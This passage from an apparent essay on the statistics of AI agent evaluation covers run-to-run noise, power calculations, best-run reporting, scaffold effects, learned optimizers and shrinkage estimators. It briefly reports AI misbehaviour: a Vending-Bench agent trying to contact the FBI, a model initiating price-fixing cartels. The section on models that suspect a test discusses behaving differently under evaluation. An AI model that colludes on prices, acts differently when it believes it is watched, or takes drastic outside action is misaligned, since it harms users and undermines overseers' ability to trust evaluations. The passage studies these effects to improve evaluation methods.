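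Most early differences between runs presumably don't change whether the agent succeeds, since runs also diverge on tasks that the agent solves every time. An early difference matters when it changes what the agent finds out, because the agent then builds on different information. Bjarnason and colleagues expect small differences to grow more on longer tasks, but they didn't test this.

### Choosing the number of runs

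Suppose one agent's true average benchmark score is two points higher than another's, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If an evaluator runs each agent once, the weaker agent scores higher 17% of the time.

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference reliably. Bjarnason and colleagues use

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ/Δ)²

where n is the number of benchmark runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. Adding 0.84 ensures that a real difference of Δ will pass that threshold 80% of the time. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' averages are noisy.

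For σ = 1.5, the median over the twelve combinations, and Δ = 2, the formula gives 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, and a five-point difference takes two. This calculation applies when σ is known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs needs about ten per agent to detect a two-point difference.

Repeated trials can be expensive. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists an average cost of $1,575 for a full run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. At that price, running two agents nine times each would cost about $28,000.

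Comparing two agents task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their success rates. Suppose both attempt the same 500 tasks once each. Both solve 120 of them, only A solves 50, only B solves 60, and neither solves the other 270. A scores 34% and B scores 36%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as coming from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 percentage points. Using the difference on each task reduces it to 2.1 points. Matching that precision without pairing would take about twice as many tasks.

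The evidence about which agent is better comes from the 110 tasks on which they differed, and B won 60 of those. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time, so this is weak evidence that B is better.

Pairing also helps prevent a common misreading of leaderboards, that two agents can't be told apart if their ranges overlap. Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate on the Android benchmark is 40%, with a range from 24% to 56%. Another agent's range may overlap with this one even though a task-by-task comparison would show a difference. But pairing can't remove the luck within each run. The power calculation still gives nine runs, because every run in that study already used the same 500 tasks.

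### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes effort when the answer is clear early, but people who can stop early tend to stop when they like the result. If an evaluator checks for a significant difference at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops running trials once it has estimated the success rate precisely enough. After each batch of attempts, it calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. By default it stops when the 97% interval is narrower than five percentage points, wherever the interval lies. It applies this kind of rule to each question and to the benchmark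 as a whole, with a fallback for when the interval has practically stopped shrinking. The Bayesian calculation doesn't need a correction for repeated checking, because the interval depends on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the reason for stopping.

Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, running every attempt and recording when the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the results of the shortened evaluations differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The tool would have skipped a smaller share of attempts with pass-or-fail scores than with continuous ones, because a single pass or fail contains at most one bit of information.

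The rule can stop testing before a rare success appears. In a simplified version, with one success rate and every rate equally plausible at the start, testing stops after 68 failures in a row, when the 97% interval runs from 0 to just under 5%. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has an even chance of failing all 68 times, and missing its ability would be serious if the capability were dangerous. Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the simplified version, testing would then continue to 348 straight failures, and the chance of missing the agent's ability would fall to 3%.

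The intervals contain the true value less often than stated. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained it about 80% of the time. An evaluator making a safety decision should probably set a tighter threshold than the default.

### Outcomes measured in money

A pass mark throws information away when outcomes come in amounts. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave language model agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee, and their score was their net worth at the end. Each model had five runs, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task had one:

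| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that gained money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has by far the best mean, but o3-mini made money more often. Sonnet's three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,400, so its mean describes its typical runs poorly. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated a delivery as having arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. It tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

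The human ranks first by worst run. Backlund and Petersson point out that this comparison is unfair to the models, because each model had five chances to do badly and the human had one. If a system has a 40% chance of losing money in any run, the worst of five independent runs will show a loss 92% of the time. Worst runs are comparable only between systems with the same number of runs.

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each agent a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and scores only the final bank balance. Its leaderboard averages five runs per model. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515 ± $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 has $11,182 ± $2,094. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the gap between these two models is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If they are already standard errors of the mean, the gap is less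 than two standard errors. In either case, the $245 difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to distinguish from chance.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with six runs per model. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three averages are far below the estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

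A mean like this could come from very different records. An agent that ends four of five runs with $15,000 and the other with $500 has a mean of $12,100, a median of $15,000 and a worst run of $500. Another agent might end every run with $12,100. An owner of many vending machines could reasonably treat the two as equal, but an owner of one machine who can't afford a bad year should prefer the second. The median is the better guide to what usually happens.

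Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models start companies with real money, gives a small example of the same spread. Five of those companies, apparently all run by one model, lost $95, $104, $134, $177 and $503. The mean loss is $203, well above the median of $134, because of the single $503 loss. These were five different businesses, so their results reflect the quality of each idea as well as luck.

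An amount of money also needs a baseline before it indicates strength. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models started five businesses each, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business with no sales. Not opening a business would have lost no money, a better result than any of the fifteen achieved. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline in its test, in which an agent manages 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Four of the five language model agents finished behind a simple program that follows fixed rules for restocking.

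Five or six runs are also a small sample for claims about behaviour. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had initiated every price-fixing cartel in a set of competitive runs, noted that there were only five runs, and added 24 more. Even if a behaviour occurs in all five runs, its true rate could be as low as 55%.

### Reporting the best run

Developers sometimes run an agent several times and publish the highest score. If scores are roughly normally distributed, as they were in most of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the expected excess of the best run over the mean depends on the number of runs:

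| Runs | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in points when σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

The best of DeepSWE-preview's ten runs on R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, 2.6 points above its mean. Compared with that best score, a rival with the same average performance but only one run would appear clearly worse.

More runs make an average more accurate, but they only raise the best score. Picking the best run also favours erratic agents. If two agents have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.8 points, the lowest and highest that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, the more erratic agent's best score in ten runs will be 1.7 points higher on average. The best run can exceed the mean by much more when outcomes are skewed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run on the original Vending-Bench must have ended with at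 least $3,370, over 50% more than its mean.

Because bits add in the best-of-N model, publishing only the best of ten runs adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to a system's apparent strength. This increase is the same for weak and strong systems, so a system with no skill would appear to have 3.3 bits.

Pass@10 also benefits from ten attempts, but its name gives the number, and a user who can check answers could achieve that success rate. A best-run score comes from a whole benchmark run that happened to go well, which a user can't reproduce at will. A developer who picked an agent for its high score can still get a fair figure by averaging new runs and excluding the original.

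## Choosing what to vary between runs

New runs give a fair average, but its meaning depends on what the evaluator changes between runs, because the evaluator is treating anything that varies as luck and anything held fixed as part of the agent's skill. If every run uses the same model, tools and tasks, the average describes that one setup. If each run uses the same model and tools but draws new tasks, the average describes the agent on tasks of that kind.

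| What changes between runs | What the average describes |
|---|---|
| The system's random choices of words or moves | One system on one task from one start |
| The starting state | The system on that task, whichever start it gets |
| The environment, such as demand in a simulated shop | The system across the conditions it might meet |
| The task | The system on a kind of work |
| The scaffold | The model, apart from the software around it |
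| The training run | The method that produced the model |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose a new training method produces coding agents whose true success rates vary with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each agent's benchmark score also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ten runs of one agent measure that agent's success rate with a standard error of 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points. As an estimate of what the method produces on average, the same ten runs have a standard error of

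√(3² + 1.5²/10) = 3.04 points,

because all ten share the luck of a single training run. Ten agents trained with different seeds and run once each would reduce it to √((3² + 1.5²)/10), or 1.06 points.

A company that has already picked an agent should rerun that agent, since customers will be using it. A researcher who claims to have found a better training method needs to train several agents with it.

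### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory puts all chance variation into one error term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that term into the contributions of tasks, scaffolds and other conditions. The evaluator first decides what to rank and which conditions the ranking should hold across.

Some conditions affect scores without affecting rankings. A hard task lowers every model's score, but if all the models attempt it, their order stays the same. Rankings can change when a condition suits one model better than another. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, for example, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points on one scaffold but by half a point on the other. Rerunning any of the four model-scaffold combinations typically moved its score by less than two points.

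For models that all attempt the same t tasks through the same s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t·s)).

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. MT is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better than others, MS is the same for scaffolds, and E is everything left over. (The same fraction will later determine how far to shrink a noisy score.)

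Suppose M is 4, MT is 10, MS is 4 and E is 10. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 4/(4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.1), or 0.63. Unlimited tasks would remove the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but would raise the reliability only to 4/6, or 0.67. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds raises it to 0.73 with the same 100 runs per model.

Someone ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, can get a much higher reliability from the same runs, because how well the scaffold suits the model is now part of what they want to measure. If scaffolds also differ in overall quality, with a variance of 2, the lasting variance between systems is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. If some scaffolds suit particular tasks better than others, with a variance of 10, the error over 50 tasks is (10 + 10 + 10)/50 = 0.6. The reliability is then 10/10.6, or 0.94.

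### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same contrast in real data. They analysed 30,859 rollouts, or recorded runs, on 22 benchmarks. Nine of these came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public evaluation platform run from Princeton, and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks taken from other benchmarks. These are the reliabilities for the nine leaderboard benchmarks, with a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores:

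| What the benchmark ranks | Reliability | Chance of ordering two random entries correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model-and-scaffold systems | 0.935 to 0.994 | 92% to 98% |
| Underlying models | 0.148 to 0.841 | 63% to 87% |

A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which system to buy and a poor guide to which company has the better model.

The lowest figure comes from Online-Mind2Web, a test of agents on live websites. It already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited number of similar ones would raise its reliability for ranking models from 0.148 to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would add no more than 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. The main limit on reliability is the number of scaffolds, since each benchmark has only two or three.

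Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. On their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The estimates are uncertain because there are so few scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

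Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing how many. Scaffolds and models contributed about equally to differences in average benchmark performance, but on individual tasks scaffolds probably contributed more than models (estimated probability 84%).

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks helps rank models on varied work. Hardy and colleagues project that using nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because each model's strengths on particular benchmarks partly average out. The full set of leaderboard runs cost over $47,000, but running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

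The pooled ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models.

These reliabilities depend on the group of models tested as well as on the benchmark. If the leading models become more alike, M shrinks and reliability falls, even on the same benchmark. The reliabilities also apply only to rankings, and the scores themselves were substantially less reliable on every benchmark, which matters to anyone checking whether a model has passed a fixed safety threshold.

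The data can't isolate rerun noise because few combinations of model, scaffold and task occur more than once. When a model fails a task it was expected to pass, the cause could be bad luck or a lasting mismatch between that model, scaffold and task, and E includes both. The difference matters for planning because rerunning the same combinations would average out only the bad luck. An evaluator could separate bad luck from mismatch by repeating a modest share of the combinations several times.

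### Repeating the training: learned update rules

Hardy and colleagues take each model as given, so their analysis doesn't cover chance variation in the training run that produced it. Learned update rules are well suited to studying this variation because they are small and some now take only hours to train. In this training, called meta-training, the rule trains many small networks, and an outer process adjusts the rule to lower those networks' final loss, a measure of their errors.

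An evaluator can rerun the same rule on a network with new random starting weights, which measures that rule, or repeat the meta-training with a new seed, which measures the procedure that produces rules. Repeating the meta-training matters because rules that differ only in their own random starting weights can perform very differently on unfamiliar kinds of task, as *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) shows.

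The largest attempt to date to train a learned optimizer was VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which took about four weeks and 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip). Its meta-training averaged over randomly drawn tasks, random starting weights for each network, and random noise added to VeLO's own weights. The noise was needed because tiny changes to VeLO's weights can completely change the course of a network's training, so meta-training aimed for good average results across slightly different versions of VeLO.

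Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks and measured how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, and over four times as many on about half. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 trials per task with different settings. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of six larger workloads from an industry benchmark. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on training runs longer than 200,000 steps.

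These results cover many tasks but only one set of trained weights. Repeating the four-week meta-training with a different seed might have produced a better or worse rule, and more tests of the first rule can't show how much the two would differ.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, retested the released VeLO on four workloads from the same industry benchmark. They compared it with five hand-designed rules at default settings and used the median over repeated trials. The score below is 1 for a rule that reaches the target fastest on every workload, and 0 for one that never reaches it in the time allowed:

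| Rule | Training target | Validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does not train networks faster, which is correct for the loss on training data. However, VeLO did best on validation data, which the network hasn't trained on and which users usually care about more. They suggest that VeLO benefited from being slow, since it had less time to overfit. The user also has to tell VeLO the planned number of steps, and they found that this number sometimes affected whether VeLO reached a training target. This contradicts the original claim that VeLO needs no tuning.

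The two studies used the same trained weights, so random variation in meta-training can't explain why their results differ. The difference must come from the choice of workloads, competing optimizers and measures, or from random variation in the individual runs.

### How AlgoPerf repeats its studies

The industry benchmark in both studies, now called AlgoPerf, measures how quickly a training algorithm brings a network to a fixed level of performance. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its first competition, in which the organisers ran five studies of every entry on each workload. Each study used a new random seed for the network's starting weights and the data. The score was the median time, and a study that missed the target counted as infinitely slow, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three of the five studies for a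 finite score.

This rule made a difference on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Only one entry passed, but the baseline and at least two other entries reached the target in one or two studies. With a single study, any of them might have looked successful.

In the division that allowed tuning, each study tried five settings and kept the fastest, so the score was the median of five best-of-five results. Scoring all entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest cutting the five studies to three, which seems sensible. An entry with an 80% chance of success in each study would succeed in at least three of five studies 94% of the time and in at least two of three 90% of the time, and running three studies would take 60% of the computing time.

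Five studies are enough for a hand-written algorithm because it is a fixed formula. For a learned update rule, they would measure only the submitted rule. To test the procedure that produced it, the organisers would need several rules from separate meta-training runs.

This hasn't come up yet on the newest leaderboard. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 entries on nine workloads, and none of the entries is a learned neural update rule. The winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, a hand-designed variant of Adam, which was implemented in PyTorch and reached six of the nine targets. A JAX version of the same algorithm finished outside the top three and reached a different set of targets, probably because the two frameworks run at different speeds. The choice of software framework can therefore affect the ranking of update rules,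 much as scaffolds affect the ranking of models.

### Cheaper meta-training

Recent learned rules take far less compute to train than VeLO, which makes repeating the meta-training practical. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained a rule in 24 GPU-hours and retrained earlier designs, including a smaller VeLO, on the same four tasks. This let them compare training recipes, which isn't possible with only the single released VeLO. On 17 unfamiliar tasks with three seeds each, Celo's typical score was 1.20 and the smaller VeLO's was 1.00, where 1 means matching the final loss of well-tuned Adam.

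The typical score here is the average of the middle half of the results. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating, but it also hides rare failures that a user would want to know about. The meta-training also included a sweep over three seeds and five learning rates. An average over seeds shows how well the meta-training recipe works, but the score of the best rule from such a sweep also reflects the selection step, so anyone hoping to match it would have to repeat the sweep.

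The successor, Celo2, needs only 4.5 GPU-hours to train, so retraining it a hundred times would take 450. In one comparison, Moudgil and colleagues used a variant of it to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.3559, slightly better than the 3.3564 of Muon, a strong hand-designed rule. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports results for a model of almost the same size, trained with four hand-designed rules and three seeds each. The standard deviations between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.006. The setups differ, but the gap of 0.0005 between Celo2 and Muon is smaller than any of these standard deviations, so the comparison looks like a tie. By contrast, the average losses of the four hand-designed rules were at least 0.018 apart, and the rules finished in the same order with every seed.

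Later work has mostly tried to make learned rules keep working through long training runs. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved Celo2 with less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training. Their rule beat AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a rule that was meta-trained only on 160-step runs and still worked over 100,000 steps.

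Comparisons like these also depend on the rest of the setup. On image tasks, Huang and colleagues found that learned rules needed much stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW did, and overfitted with the amount that suited AdamW. If an evaluator fixed the augmentation at AdamW's best setting, repeating the experiment a hundred times would make the comparison very precise, but it would still be rather unfair to the learned rules.

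### Flaws that every run shares

Repeating a run averages out only the factors that vary between runs. Suppose a benchmark's tests wrongly accept an empty answer on one task in ten. An agent that always submits an empty answer will score exactly 10% every time, so even ten thousand runs won't reveal that it can't do any of the tasks. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that a benchmark can be perfectly reliable and still not measure what its name suggests.

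Partly shared errors are harder to notice. If each run's error has variance V and any two runs' errors have correlation r, the average of n runs has variance

V · (r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.2, even unlimited runs leave a variance of 0.2V, the same as five independent runs. The spread between runs also understates the error, because part of the error is shared by every run. A standard error calculated from the spread of ten such runs will be about half the true value, and one calculated from a hundred runs will be about a fifth of it.

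One remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if something disturbs it along the way. An evaluator can test for this by changing the starting state, or interfering halfway through, and checking whether the system still reaches the target.

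One solver of the eight-state puzzle has memorised the moves for a single shuffle, and another can solve any shuffle. In a hundred runs from the memorised shuffle, both score 3 bits every time. If the evaluator makes one random move in the middle of each run, the second solver recovers, but the first plays out the rest of its list and ends up in the wrong position. If the first solver's end positions are then effectively random, its average drops to 1.09 bits. The bottle cap also fails this kind of test, because it does nothing to put the water back if somebody pours it out.

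AlgoPerf's first competition used a version of this test. Most of its workloads had hidden variants with small changes to the network, and an entry that couldn't train the variant quickly enough lost its score on the original. On a workload for predicting molecular properties, five algorithms in the tuning division, including the baseline, lost their scores this way.

Metz and colleagues found one of VeLO's weaknesses by interrupting it. On 620 tasks, they stopped VeLO partway through training and compared several ways of continuing. Carrying on past the planned end gave the worst final loss on 52% of the tasks. In meta-training, VeLO had always started from random weights and finished on schedule, so no number of ordinary runs would have exposed the problem. Huang and colleagues built a similar disturbance into meta-training by often restarting from a saved point partway through an earlier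 run, and the resulting rules performed better on long runs.

A perturbation test can only reveal weaknesses to the disturbances the experimenter thought to try. If a disturbance makes the target unreachable, failure to reach it is not evidence of a weakness in the system.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a puzzle solver or an update rule, a current language model can recognise that it is being tested, which makes its steering harder to measure. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of its runs.

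A model might behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it does, and it suspects a test in nearly every run, the average across runs would describe its behaviour under suspicion. Adding runs would make that average more precise, but no closer to the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Changing the task or the starting state wouldn't help either, unless the change also made the test harder to recognise.

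An evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If it shows suspicion in 96% of runs, about 40 of every 1,000 remain. If the model misbehaves in 2% of such runs, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 will show it. Those 40 may also be unusual, for instance because they come from the most realistic scenarios. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

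## Shrinking noisy scores toward the group

Even a well-designed set of runs leaves some luck in the scores. If an evaluator has scored many systems, the group's results can help correct for it. A system that scores far above the others is probably strong, but it was probably lucky too, so the best guess at its strength lies between its own score and the group's average. Moving the estimate toward the average in this way is called shrinkage.

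As in classical test theory, treat each score as a true strength plus luck. If the two are unrelated, their variances add, so

variance of scores = variance of true strengths + variance of luck.

A shrunk estimate has the form

group mean + w × (score − group mean),

where w is the weight on the system's own score. With w = 1 the score stays as it is, and with w = 0 every system gets the group mean. Lowering w removes more of the luck, but also more of the system's real difference from the group. The average squared error is

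(1 − w)² × skill variance + w² × luck variance,

which is smallest when

w = skill variance/(skill variance + luck variance).

The best weight is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from skill, the same fraction that generalizability theory calls reliability.

For example, suppose true strengths in a group average 6 bits with a standard deviation of 2, and one system has a bias-corrected estimate of 12 bits. With the noise of the best-of-N estimate, the results are:

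| Runs | Noise (bits) | Weight on own score | Shrunk estimate (bits) | Typical remaining error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 9.2 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 12.0 | 0.14 |

Evaluators rarely know how much true strength varies between systems, but they can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the scores. If one-run scores have a variance of 7.4 and luck accounts for 3.4 of that, differences in true strength account for the other 4. If the scores vary no more than luck would explain, the weight on each system's own score is zero, and the evaluator has no evidence that the systems differ.

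When all systems have the same number of runs, shrinkage moves every score toward the group mean by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. When the number of runs differs, shrinkage can reverse the order of two systems. For example, a system that scores 12 bits in one run shrinks to 9.2, while a system that averages 10 bits over ten runs shrinks only to 9.8 and ranks higher.

The weight formula gives the best rule of its kind, but other rules can do better when the noise is lopsided, as it is in a one-run estimate. If true strengths follow a bell curve, a full calculation with the best-of-N likelihood puts the 12-bit system at 8.5 bits instead of 9.2. With this calculation, no single run can raise the estimate above 8.8 bits, however good it is, because an ordinary system could plausibly have had a lucky run. After ten runs, the two calculations agree to within 0.1 bits.

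### The James–Stein estimator

In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage beats separate averages even without any assumption about how the true values are spread. Their estimator calculates the weight from the scores themselves. For J systems whose scores all have the same known luck variance,

w = 1 − (J − 3) × luck variance/S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their mean. The fraction estimates luck's share of the total variance, and subtracting 3 from J makes that estimate unbiased.

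The theorem covers four or more quantities with bell-shaped noise. Whatever the true values are, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate scores. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* explains that each score is unbiased, but the scores as a group are too spread out because luck adds to their variance. Shrinking the scores removes this extra spread. If the true values are far apart, S is large and w is close to 1, so the estimator changes the scores little.

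Shrinking can reduce error substantially. Suppose there are 20 systems, and skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in their scores. If each system's own score is used to estimate its skill, the expected total squared error is 20, in units of the luck variance. Someone who knew the group's true mean and spread could reduce this to 10. The James–Stein estimator, which estimates both from the scores, reduces it to 11.5.

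The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated, such as a chess program's rating, the weight of a parcel and the rainfall in Lima. In practice, unrelated quantities usually differ so much relative to their noise that the improvement is tiny. The improvement also applies only to the total error, so some individual estimates can get worse.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the method on the batting averages (the share of turns at bat that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players. They used the players' averages over their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The overall average was 0.265, and the weight on each player's own record was only 0.21, so Roberto Clemente, who had started the season at 0.400, got an estimate of 0.294. He hit 0.346 for the rest of the season.

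Shrinkage cut the total squared error from about 0.077 to 0.022, and the shrunk estimate was closer for 16 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris (1977) stress that a statistician can expect such an improvement whatever the players' true abilities. Baseball is a favourable case, though, because luck has a large effect over 45 turns at bat and professional players are fairly similar. In the textbook chapter's version of the test, which uses 90 turns per player and partly artificial data, even giving every player the group average produces a lower total error (0.0266) than using their own records (0.0425). The total error for James–Stein is 0.0218.

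### Pass rates

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, evaluators often describe the group's success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two settings, a and b, act like imaginary successes and failures. An agent with c successes in m runs gets the estimate

(c + a)/(m + a + b).

This shrinks the agent's own success rate toward the group's average, a/(a + b), with a weight of m/(m + a + b) on the agent's own rate. Laplace's rule is the case a = b = 1, which treats every success rate as equally plausible before any runs.

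The choice of group can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose an agent passes all five of its runs. Laplace's rule gives 6/7, or 86%. But if similar agents average 30% on such tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the matching settings are a = 6 and b = 14, and the estimate is 11/25, or 44%. It would take 50 passes in 50 runs to raise the estimate to 80%.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of each model's success rate, with credible intervals. If every model has the same number of attempts, Laplace's rule ranks them exactly as their raw pass rates do, but the intervals help an evaluator see when two models are too close to rank.

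Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that pass-or-fail results from repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts with a fixed chance of success would, especially for agents. When they added a parameter for this extra variation to a model of agent ability and task difficulty, the model fitted results from a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark markedly better. An evaluator who ignores the extra variation will underestimate the noise in the scores and shrink them too little.

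### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Evaluation data usually have several levels, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within benchmarks, and benchmarks within subjects. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together and shrinks each estimate toward that of the group it belongs to.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for building such models. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. The statistical model shrinks each benchmark score toward the language model's score for that subject (coding or reasoning), each subject score toward the language model's overall level, and that level toward the average of both language models.

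In a simpler version with only two subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were 6,768 reasoning questions and only 1,257 coding questions. HiBayES instead estimated overall performance as midway between the two subject scores, with a much wider interval. Averaging the two subject scores would give a similar central figure, so the main gain here is the more cautious interval.

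Pooling matters more in their agent example, which covers 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, with ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, predicted the data better than one that didn't. The clustering near 0 and 1 also affects how far to shrink. Settings of a = b = 0.2 might describe such rates, and one success in one attempt then gives an estimate of 86%, compared with 67% under Laplace's rule.

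Luettgau and colleagues compared the fit of different models, but they didn't check the estimates against known true scores. Their rule for calling two systems equivalent also seems too loose. It applies when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which can easily happen if the second system has had so few runs that its interval is very wide.

A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a resampling method that also accounts for the grouping. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a method that always returned the same number would also be stable.

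Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same levels without shrinking anything. They average attempts within each task, then tasks within each business scenario, and keep track of the uncertainty at each step. For M tasks with n attempts each, the variance of a scenario's average is

(variance between tasks + average luck variance of one attempt/n)/M.

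The benefit is a realistic margin of error. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which is far too small for predicting performance on new tasks. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks.

Their results for a language model before and after extra training also show that shrinkage would be more worthwhile for individual tasks than for scenario averages. The training raised the average pass rate in each of five business scenarios by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points, with standard errors of about one point. Because each scenario has around a hundred tasks, shrinking these gains toward their mean would lower the largest only to about 14.0. Results for individual tasks are much noisier. In the scenario with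 the largest gain, pass rates changed on 97 of 104 tasks, but only 46 of the changes were statistically significant.

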